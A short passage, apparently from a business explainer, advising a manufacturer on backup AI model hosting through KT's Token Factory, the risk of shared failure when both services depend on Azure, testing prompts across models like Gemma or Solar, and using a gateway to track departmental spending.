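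Token Factory could serve as the backup, but only with a model that KT runs itself. If the manufacturer chose GPT through KT and KT's supplier ran it on Azure, both services could fail together. The backup would also need its own copy of any documents the AI has to read, because the originals would be unavailable during the outage. The manufacturer should test the switch with a few days' real work, since a prompt written for GPT may give poor results with Gemma or Solar.

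If the manufacturer's only problem is not knowing how much each department spends, it could keep its existing model contracts and use a gateway like Uracle's to track and limit spending across them.
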